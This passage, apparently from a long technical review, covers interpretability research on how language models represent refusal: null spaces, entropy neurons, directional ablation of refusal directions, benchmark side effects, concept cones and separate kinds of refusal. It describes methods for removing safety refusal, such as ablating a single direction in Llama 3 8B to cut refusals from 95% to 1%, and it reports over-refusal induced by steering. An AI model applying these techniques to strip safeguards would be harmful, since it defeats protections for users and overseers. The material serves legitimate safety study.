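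A direction that is null for one readout may affect another, so finding that a safety-related direction barely affects the final word scores does not show that it is irrelevant to capability.

### Null directions in real models

Language models have effective null spaces, and the best-studied one belongs to the unembedding matrix, the final map from the residual stream to a score for each token. Any matrix has a set of orthogonal input directions, each of which it scales by a factor called a singular value. A direction is in the null space if its singular value is zero, and in the effective null space if its singular value is close to zero.

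In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed these factors for the smallest GPT-2 model, whose unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. A map into a larger space can preserve all the information in its input, but here the factors drop sharply to near zero at about the 755th. Roughly a dozen directions therefore have almost no direct effect on which word comes next.

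The model still uses the null directions. Certain neurons in the last MLP layer, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely into them. These neurons have unusually large output weights even though training penalises large weights, which suggests they do something useful. They work through normalisation, a step just before the unembedding that rescales the vector to a standard size. Adding length in a null direction makes the vector's other components smaller after rescaling.

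For example, suppose the final vector is (4, 3, 0). Normalisation divides it by its length, and two words then get scores of ten times the first and second normalised entries. The length is 5, so the scores are 8 and 6, and the first word has a probability of about 88%. Now an entropy neuron adds 12 to the third entry, which neither word's score uses. The vector (4, 3, 12) has length 13, so the scores fall to about 3.1 and 2.3, and the first word is still more likely than the second, but its probability falls to about 68%.

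To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale adjust and once holding it fixed. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. In GPT-2, one of these neurons seems to make the model less confident when text repeats itself and the next word looks obvious. Holding it at its earlier average cut the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by up to 70%.

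The size of the null space depends partly on training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the residual stream during training. The version with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so.

A follow-up, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), found traces of the same mechanism in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of learned features. Most features are active on few tokens, but "dense" ones are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and researchers had wondered whether these were just noise. Near the end of the model, only 0.4% of features were noticeably aligned with the ten weakest directions of the unembedding matrix. Three quarters of the aligned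 features were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of all dense features. Ablating some of them changed the entropy of the output far more than ablating random features did. For the pair tested further, the change shrank when the normalisation scale was frozen. Others had a negligible effect on entropy, so the weak directions may carry several kinds of signal.

### Why null directions are not inert

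A few directions have no effect on any part of the model. For example, GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry changes nothing, and that direction could not carry a refusal signal. Other parts of the model can still respond to an effective null direction of the unembedding matrix, however.

The effect of such a direction depends on those other parts. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing normalisation with a fixed linear map. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons were still the top entropy neurons, but ablating them no longer changed the model's error. Without normalisation, the entropy of the model's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 and it became overconfident, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that the neurons were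 not the only cause. Fine-tuning with normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons' effect but did not eliminate it. The toy model predicts this kind of failure when later layers change, although this result concerns confidence and not safety.

Entropy neurons can also change which answer a model gives. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*Context Copying Modulation*, 2025) gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", and then the start of the same sentence to complete. They sorted the answers into those that copied the false statement, those that followed what the model had learned in training, and those that did neither. In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 entropy neurons turned 2.5% of the "neither" answers into copies, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. The effect is small, and only 0.4% of the answers that followed training switched to copying.

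Attention uses the unembedding's weak directions more heavily. An attention head must divide a fixed amount of attention among the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant, and it often puts the excess on the first token. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that in LLaMa2 13B the first token's vector lies almost entirely in the 5% of directions to which the unembedding responds most weakly. Filtering out those directions made predictions much worse. Swapping their contents between prompts, with the first token left intact, did not worsen predictions as sharply, so Cancedda concluded that these directions mainly serve to absorb spare attention.

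That conclusion now looks incomplete. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, also left the first token alone and shuffled the weak components among the other tokens in four consecutive layers. They used passages containing a false fact and measured how often the model preferred the passage's answer to the true one. The shuffling reduced this rate from 88% to 22% in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions with no passage fell by at most two percentage points on each of three sets.

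As a control, Kuleshova and colleagues shuffled directions from the middle of the unembedding's range, enough to do the same damage to general text prediction. The preference for the passage's answer fell only to 81%, but accuracy on the yes-or-no questions dropped by 14 to 17 points. Shuffling the weak components had a milder effect in Llama-3.1-8B, reducing the preference from 83% to 65%. The researchers suspect that the weak components influence attention but have not traced the mechanism.

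Someone who tested Qwen only on factual recall would have concluded that disturbing these directions was harmless. An experiment that removes refusal and then runs a narrow set of benchmarks could lead to the same mistake.

### What is mathematics and what is analogy

The null-space algebra is the same for brains and language models. It is more reliable in a language model because researchers can read the matrices directly instead of estimating them from recordings. But it covers only one linear step at a time. Normalisation and the nonlinear parts of MLPs can make a null change affect the output, as happens with the entropy neurons.

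The comparison between safety and motor preparation is only an analogy. A safety component that contributes nothing to a cooking question isn't preparing for anything, and it becomes potent because the request is different, not because time has passed. The monkey experiments are therefore no evidence that safety training avoids changing the directions that capability uses. Only measurements of real safety updates can show whether it does.

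The limits on separation may also differ between monkeys and language models. In the cursor experiments, the monkeys' null activity stayed coupled to their potent activity. But an experimenter can edit a language model's activations along any chosen direction, even to create combinations that the model would never produce by itself. Training is more constrained, because it can change activations only by changing weights that many inputs share.

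## Does removing refusal leave capability intact?

If the null-space account is right, removing refusal should leave benchmark scores unchanged. Arditi and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2024 on 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The developers of Qwen and Yi taught safety by fine-tuning on example responses, while those of Gemma and Llama trained on preferences between responses, so the results don't depend on one style of safety training.

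### One direction, two tests

In each model, the refusal direction r is the difference between the average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. Directional ablation then removes each activation's component along it, as in the toy model:

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

The researchers did this throughout the model, so that no later part could write the component back.

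Removing refusal from Llama 3 8B reduced the share of responses to 100 harmful instructions that contained a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. The two measures can disagree, because a response without a refusal phrase may still be harmless. For example, when Llama 3 70B was asked for proof that the Earth is flat after its refusal was removed, it offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

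In the opposite test, adding r to the activations on 100 harmless instructions made the models start refusing them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two signals is high. Raising one causes a refusal, but removing it won't prevent refusals caused by the other. If the model instead refuses only when both are high, removing one prevents every refusal, but raising one alone may do nothing. Arditi and colleagues therefore needed both tests to claim that a single direction controls refusal.

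Whether a single direction is necessary for refusal depends on the model and on what else is in the prompt. After ablation, the Llama 2 models still gave no harmful answer to most harmful requests if the developer's standard safety instructions came first. Without those instructions, they complied with most of these requests. The Qwen models complied about as often with or without the instructions.

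A direction can also pass both tests and still carry much more than refusal. If the model needed it to form sentences, for example, ablating it would end refusals along with all other coherent text. One check was to ask Llama 3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence after ablation. It did, which suggests that ablation had not simply blocked the words. Testing whether the model's other capabilities are intact requires benchmarks.

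### What happened to the benchmark scores

Arditi and colleagues ran six benchmarks on every model before and after removing the direction. The table gives the changes in percentage points across the 13 models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mean change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science questions | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
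| WinoGrande | Working out what a sentence refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

On the first five benchmarks, most of the changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K and from 56.8 to 54.8 on MMLU. Yi 34B also had significant but smaller losses on MMLU and WinoGrande. No other model lost more than 1.6 points on GSM8K, so the Qwen 7B result may reflect a poorly isolated direction in that model, but it still shows that removing refusal does not always leave capability intact.

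TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. After ablation, it called the reports intriguing and suggested reasons for a cover-up. Ablation may have left intact the model's knowledge that there was no good evidence for alien ships, and only made it more likely to go along with the question. But benchmarks measure a model's answers, and these answers were worse. Arditi and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw the same fall after removing safety behaviour by fine-tuning, so it is probably not specific to ablation.

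The researchers also measured the models' average error in predicting text. On ordinary web text, it changed by less than 0.03 from a baseline of about 2 or more. On answers written by the unedited models, it rose in all 13 models, most noticeably in Yi 34B, from 0.191 to 0.259. Almost any edit that shifts the probabilities would raise this error, because the original model had chosen those words as the most likely ones. The rise therefore doesn't show that the answers became worse.

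These results support the null-space account's prediction fairly well, but ablating the refusal direction is not quite the same as deleting ΔW, the change made by safety training, which is what the prediction concerned. Arditi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of four models and found that the refusal direction was largely present before safety training. In the base versions, which had only been pre-trained, harmful requests already produced activations along the chat model's refusal direction, even though base models do not refuse.

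Safety training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to refusal, so ablating the direction removes both the representation and its link to refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Pre-training presumably produced this representation because it helps predict text, so removing it should make the model worse at some task. Testing whether the model can recognise dangerous drug combinations is more likely to reveal that loss than testing it on grade-school mathematics.

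### Zero is not the normal value

Ablation sets a component to zero, which would be harmless if ordinary requests had a value near zero anyway. In the toy model they did. But suppose that harmless requests have an average third entry of 5 and harmful ones have an average of 8. Subtracting one average from the other gives (0, 0, 3), which points in the right direction but no longer shows the 5 that both have in common. Ablation removes that as well:

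harmful: (2, 1, 8) → (2, 1, 0)

harmless: (2, 1, 5) → (2, 1, 0)

If a capability readout is (1, 1, 0.5), its output on the harmless request falls from 5.5 to 3. The model has lost both the difference that signals harm and a constant that later layers may rely on.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed measuring the component from a reference point instead of from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. If m is the average activation on harmless requests, the corrected edit is:

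x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂ + (r̂·m)r̂

The last term puts the normal value back. In the example, the harmful request becomes (2, 1, 5) and the harmless request stays at (2, 1, 5), so the capability readout on the harmless request stays at 5.5.

They tested the idea on ten models. The clearest case was a recurrent model from the RWKV family, which processes text by updating a running state instead of using a transformer's attention. Plain ablation made it produce a jumble of digits and word fragments, while the corrected edit gave coherent text. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was a much larger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. Because the evidence is sample outputs from a single model, it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

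Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the whole vector r from the activations at a single layer. This reduced refusal about as much as ablation did, but it pushed activations on harmless prompts far from their usual values. In Llama 3 8B, the error on the model's own earlier answers rose from 0.195 to 0.441 after subtraction, compared with 0.213 after ablation. A loss of capability after an intervention can therefore come from pushing activations far outside their normal range, and does not by itself show that refusal and capability depend on each other.

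After Marshall and colleagues used the affine correction to fix this component's value, the probability of refusal still differed somewhat between harmful and harmless prompts, so the component did not fully determine refusal. The direction they used may have been slightly wrong, or the models may have carried information about refusal elsewhere, possibly along other directions.

### Newer models and a random control

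Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, repeated the removal on six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. As a control, which Arditi and colleagues did not report for their benchmarks, they also removed a random direction in the same way. They tested both edited versions on 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Model | Original score (%) | Change after removing the refusal direction | Change after removing a random direction |
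|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Removing the refusal direction lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 2.1 points, a net loss of 21 questions and the largest change in any score. In the other five models, removing it changed the score by at most 0.7 points, about as much as removing random directions did.

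Removing the refusal direction barely lowers MMLU scores, but the same is true of the control, which removes a random direction. If activations were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would hold on average only 1/4,096 of their squared length, so removing it would have little effect. The comparison shows that the refusal direction is not unusually important for MMLU, but it doesn't establish that safety training put refusal in a direction that capabilities don't use, because removing most single directions would also barely change the scores. A more demanding control would remove directions unrelated to safety along which activations vary as much as they do along the refusal direction.

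*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested the opposite of removing refusal. Strengthening a learned refusal feature in the Phi-3 model lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. As a rough control, strengthening a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more. Much of the damage therefore probably came from altering the model's activations, whatever the feature represented, rather than from a trade-off between safety and capability.

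Later results mostly agree that removing refusal causes only a small average loss of capability. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports mean changes of between −4.2 and +0.9 points on five benchmarks across 42 edited versions of ten open models, including some of the newest. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) found that removing refusal from code-writing models exposed existing ability but did not add any.

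### What the scores can miss

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and Nguyen and colleagues allowed each model only four tokens to answer, taking the first letter from A to D that appeared. This measures whether a model can pick an answer immediately, so it cannot detect a model that fails halfway through a long proof or whose explanation no longer supports its answer. The format may also affect the scores, since Qwen3-14B scored lower than the smaller Qwen3-8B even before any edit.

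The same experiments show that an edit can change a model's self-reports while barely changing its MMLU score. Nguyen and colleagues were mainly studying whether a model can detect that someone else wrote the opening of its answer. They supplied the first words of a model's response to a harmful request, then asked the model whether it had meant to say them. Qwen3-14B said it had meant its own responses 41.8 percentage points more often than those with supplied openings. Removing the refusal direction reduced this gap to 0.5 points, and removing random directions reduced it to an average of −3.1. MMLU moved by less than a point in both cases. In Gemma-3-27B, removing random directions left the gap roughly unchanged, so models differ in how sensitive their self-reports are to this kind of edit.

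The researchers could not find a clean refusal direction in Gemma-3-12B. They concluded that their edit had removed a substantial amount of harmless behaviour along with refusal, even though the model's MMLU score barely changed, from 71.2 to 71.3.

Performance can fall much more on tasks that require longer output. One edited model in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, outside the main set of 42, lost 53 points on a coding test but only 9.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A program must be correct throughout, so small errors that would not change a multiple-choice answer can break it. This edit was unusually damaging, but testing the model only on knowledge questions would have badly underestimated the damage.

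There is less evidence on long reasoning. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) removed several refusal directions at once and let reasoning models work through MMLU questions in full before answering. Scores were mostly stable in the larger models, and Qwen3-8B kept its score after repeated ablations. Qwen3-14B's score fell, and the researchers could not explain why. Its score did not fall in the four-token test, but that test used a different edit, so the comparison does not show that removing refusal harmed long reasoning specifically.

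Calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) could also get worse without affecting these scores, because a model can give the same answer with different confidence. The higher error on the models' own text shows that ablation shifts their probabilities, but not whether the new probabilities are less accurate.

Judgement is harder to score, and the results are less reassuring. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of intervention on three models with two to eight billion weights. Suppressing refusal changed reasoning scores by less than two percentage points on average, but it made the models more sycophantic, so that they agreed with users when they should not have, and it worsened moral judgement in some of them. Someone using such a model for advice might reasonably count this as a loss of capability, although mathematics and science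 benchmarks would not detect it.

### Selecting for small side effects

In most of these experiments, the researchers also chose directions partly because removing them had little effect on anything but refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions for each model and discarded those whose removal changed its predictions on harmless prompts too much. From the rest, they kept the one whose removal best suppressed refusal.

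The toy model shows how filtering for small side effects affects the result. Suppose that an ordinary request is (2, 1, 0), a harmful one is (2, 1, 3) and the capability readout is (1, 1, 0). The harmful request has a larger component than the ordinary one along both of two candidate directions, (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Ablating the first direction reduces the harmful request's third entry from 3 to 0, and ablating the second reduces it to 0.12, so either would remove all or nearly all of a refusal signal in that entry. But ablating the first leaves the readout on the ordinary request at 3, while ablating the second reduces it to 2.28. A researcher who filters for small side effects will therefore choose the first and report that removing refusal does not reduce capability.

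Siu and colleagues found that without such a filter, interventions on refusal often had more than twice the side effects on other behaviour. In the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, no direction for plain ablation of refusal passed the filter, so their main results omit that combination. Leaving out such cases makes refusal look more separable than it is across all the models researchers tried.

However, the filter does not guarantee good benchmark scores. It checks predictions on a small set of ordinary prompts, and removing a direction that passes can still damage mathematics or coding. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found that the side-effect score used for selection had almost no correlation with capability loss across 56 edited models. That score was based only on the first token of each response. A measure covering whole answers correlated moderately with the losses.

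Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful search for the best direction. Finding one suitable direction is enough to show that refusal can be suppressed with little loss of capability, for the model and benchmarks tested. It is much weaker evidence about how the model organises refusal, because the same model could contain other directions that also affect refusal and that its capabilities use.

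## Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues computed all their candidate directions by subtracting averages. This method can show that one such direction controls refusal, but not how many other directions also do. Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for others in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

### Searching for directions

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients, as ordinary training does, but they kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only a single vector, which started out random. They optimized the vector so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

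Because of the last requirement, the search selects for small side effects, whereas Arditi and colleagues filtered their candidates afterwards. The new directions suppressed refusal about as well as the usual ones and did less damage on TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which every model's score fell in the previous section. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 61.1 to 52.8 when the researchers ablated the usual direction, but only to 56.7 with the new one. Across the models, the loss was about 40% smaller with the new directions. Some of the TruthfulQA loss therefore came from the particular direction used, rather than from suppressing refusal.

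### Cones of directions

The researchers then searched for several orthogonal directions b₁, b₂, … at once, and required mixtures of them to control refusal as well. A concept cone is the set of all such mixtures with no negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … , with every λ ≥ 0

With two directions, the cone is the wedge between them. It excludes negative weights because a mixture such as b₁ − b₂ could push the model towards refusal and away from it at the same time.

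The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective, and this happened faster in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit. The effect of model size may arise because larger models have wider residual streams (5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen model tested and 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves room for more distinct directions.

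A model can have a concept cone for refusal and still have only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the first two entries of its activation add up to more than 3. It refuses a harmful request at (2, 2), where the sum is 4. Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), ablating (0, 1) leaves (2, 0), and ablating the direction halfway between them leaves (0, 0). Ablating any direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1), inclusive, brings the sum down to 2 or less, so the model stops refusing. Adding any of these directions at length 3 to a harmless request at (0.5, 0.5) raises the sum from 1 to at least 4, so the model refuses. The toy model has a two-dimensional concept cone but only one readout for refusal, (1, 1).

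### Orthogonal directions that are not independent

Later layers can also mix orthogonal directions. Give the toy activation a third entry that has nothing to do with refusal, and suppose that the next layer adds half of the first entry to the second:

no ablation: (2, 2, 6) → (2, 3, 6)

first entry ablated: (0, 2, 6) → (0, 2, 6)

The first and second entries are orthogonal directions, but ablating the first lowers the second entry after the layer from 3 to 2. The cosine between the activation and the second direction falls from 0.43 to 0.32. In this example, ablating the second direction does not affect the first, while in the real models each direction affected the other.

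Representational independence, the stricter standard from the first section, rules out such pairs. Wollschläger and colleagues searched again, this time penalising any change in the activations' cosine with one direction when the other was ablated. They found a refusal direction nearly independent of the usual one, then another nearly independent of both, and continued until they had five.

All five directions suppressed refusal much better than random ones, but those found later tended to have weaker effects. The model may contain only a few independent refusal directions, or the search may get harder because each new direction has to be independent of all the earlier ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

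When the researchers ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each added direction and, at four, exceeded that of the usual direction. Ablating several directions of the usual kind, taken from different layers, did not produce this gain. The researchers conclude that the independent directions correspond to distinct mechanisms. But the toy model could produce the same result with only one readout. Without the mixing layer, its two directions do not affect each other, and ablating both lowers the sum to 0 instead of 2. The experiments are better evidence that refusal signals travel along several routes than that the model makes separate decisions to refuse.

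The search could also have found directions that the model never uses in practice. To test this, the researchers looked for text that, when appended to a harmful request, would reduce the activation along one of the independent directions. They found some, so inputs alone can change the activation along that direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected prompts for eleven kinds of refusal. Six concerned safety, content policy or unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two covered incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last was over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request.

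Subtracting averages gave a direction for each kind of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for the same kind computed from different prompts had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so the estimates were stable. Directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to orthogonal. The directions for safety and policy refusals formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities and unclear requests formed another.

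A cosine of 0.5 looks like evidence of a shared refusal component, but the method could produce it anyway. All the kinds except over-refusal used the same pool of harmless prompts for the subtraction. Let a and b be the average activations for two kinds of refused request and c the average for the harmless prompts, all measured from a common centre. If the three are orthogonal and equally long, then

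cos(a − c, b − c) = |c|² / (2|c|²) = 0.5

The two directions are similar here only because both contain −c. Angles alone therefore cannot show whether the kinds of refusal share a mechanism.

Joad and colleagues also steered the models by adding a direction to the activations while each model wrote its answer. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates across the eleven directions in Gemma 2 9B.

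| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| Second | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| Third | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| Strongest | 98–100% | 88–100% |

The last row is not very informative, because any direction that makes a model refuse nearly everything will get these scores. The middle rows vary more, but largely because some directions need more strength to reach nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. At the second strength, the direction for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. At the third strength, which was twice as high, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced rates of 100% and 66%.

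The directions differ more in how the model refuses. When researchers steered Gemma along the "treats the model as a person" direction and asked it how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. In the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the wording followed the direction less closely, and the "treats the model as a person" direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

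Steering by adding almost any of the eleven directions can make a model refuse, but ablating one of them often fails to stop refusals. On a common set of prompts that each model normally refused, ablating one of the eleven directions ended 0–14% of refusals in Gemma, 14–39% in Llama and 1–74% in Qwen. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds ended 81%, 70% and 87%, respectively.

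A shared component would explain why the mixed direction works better. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and a specific part, and that all these parts are orthogonal and equally long. The cosine between any two directions is then 0.5 again. Ablating one direction leaves half of an activation's shared component in place. Averaging eleven directions shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared part, so ablating the average leaves only a twelfth of the shared component.

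The exact figures for single directions are less certain. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating their main safety direction ended most safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% of refusals it ended in Gemma on the common set.

### Shared and specific features

To look inside these directions, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool from an earlier section that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of learned features:

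x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is on the current token. Nearly all the z values are zero. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B has 16,384 features. Researchers can often interpret a feature by reading the prompts that activate it most.

For each of eleven kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 features whose frequency differed most between refused prompts and answered harmless ones. In each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists, whereas random lists would have almost no features in common. Only about 1,200 features appeared on any list.

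The shared pool of harmless prompts may explain some of this overlap, because a feature that is rarely active on those prompts is more likely to appear on the ten lists that used them. It cannot explain all of the overlap, because the over-refusal list used different harmless prompts and still contained the common features.

Joad and colleagues describe a reusable core of refusal features and a tail of features specific to some kinds of refusal. Features in the tail match particular styles, such as a short reply that the request makes no sense or a repeated legal disclaimer. Steering with a small set of refusal features produced a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker effects. The core features may not have fixed meanings, though. One seemed to represent commissioned harmful messages in the combined data but requests for unsupported media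 in another dataset.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) similarly found that refusal vectors built by three methods agreed in a small set of dimensions that accounted for most of the steering effect, but differed in the rest. Two directions can therefore be far from parallel and still steer a model in the same way.

If some features are specific to one kind of refusal, suppressing them should leave other kinds in place. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B with harmful requests and with questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. They used an autoencoder to find features associated with each.

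| Features suppressed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Suppressing random features changed nothing, and the model kept answering ordinary questions throughout. Each category had at most 20 prompts, so the difference between 95% and 100% could be a single prompt.

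The drop to 35% also overstates how much the model's behaviour changed, because the table counts refusals by their phrasing. A separate AI judge distinguished formal refusals from deflections, such as changing the subject. It classed 65% of the original answers to questions about the model as refusals and 35% as deflections. After suppression, 40% were refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither, so the model had mostly shifted from refusing to deflecting. For harmful requests, the share that was neither rose from 0% to 25%, so suppression changed more than the wording of those answers.

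Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-request direction while the model was refusing questions about itself. The model still refused most of them, but words and phrases about harm and safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size produced at most 2.2 per 100 tokens. Adding the direction for questions about the model when the model was given harmful requests changed its wording much less.

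Over-refusal may be less uniform than refusal of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles harmless tasks with alarming content, such as classifying the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The over-refusal direction varied from task to task, and its average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced over-refusal, so ablating it is a poor way to fix over-refusal.

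They also found that activations on over-refused prompts spread across more dimensions than those on refused harmful prompts. But the over-refused prompts came from several tasks, and their activations clustered by task, so at least some of the extra dimensions may represent the task rather than refusal.

### Information, control and removal

The number of refusal directions could mean how many directions carry information about refusal, how many can control it, or how many must be removed to eliminate it.

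Information about refusal is the easiest to find. If an entry in the toy model copies the refusal signal but no later layer uses it, a classifier could predict refusals perfectly from that entry, even though changing it would not affect the model's behaviour. Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that in small Qwen models, many directions together predicted the decision to refuse better than any single direction. It found no compact site that selectively controlled the decision.

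In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably both induce and suppress a behaviour, with little or no improvement from adding more. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One dimension was enough for refusals that came from safety training, as Arditi and colleagues had found. Several methods of choosing that dimension gave different directions that worked about equally well, so a steering dimensionality of one does not mean that only one direction would work.

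When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, however, including a question comparing nuclear fission with fusion, even five dimensions did not reliably control refusal. The method may partly explain this, because the researchers derived the directions for instructed refusal from written answers and the safety directions from prompts. But ablating the safety directions also left most instructed refusals in place, so a model can refuse without relying on them.

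Preventing refusal can require removing more directions than are needed to induce it, because removing one signal does not stop another from triggering refusal, as in the previous section's example. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports that removing one direction largely suppressed refusal in smaller Qwen 3 reasoning models, while larger ones required removing several.

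This third number matters most for the null-space account because capability might depend on any of the additional directions. A benchmark result for removing one direction therefore does not show that removing several is harmless. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 3B's answers began to become incoherent when they ablated three or five dimensions.

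## Are other safety behaviours separate from refusal?

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal itself or the harmfulness of a request. The difference matters for capability because some ordinary tasks depend on recognising harm but not on refusing.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the harmless requests that models sometimes refuse and the harmful requests that they sometimes answer. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. At each position, they compared the activations for these requests with a cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and a cluster from harmless requests that it answered.

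For harmful requests that the model answered, activations were closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the request but closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

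Subtracting averages at these two positions gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so both could still have acted through the same signal.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues used a task where the two would have opposite effects. They asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request about making a cake, the answer was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the answer was "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No", as if the request were harmless. The refusal direction therefore seems to make models more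 likely to use words of refusal, whatever those words mean in context, rather than more likely to judge a request harmful.

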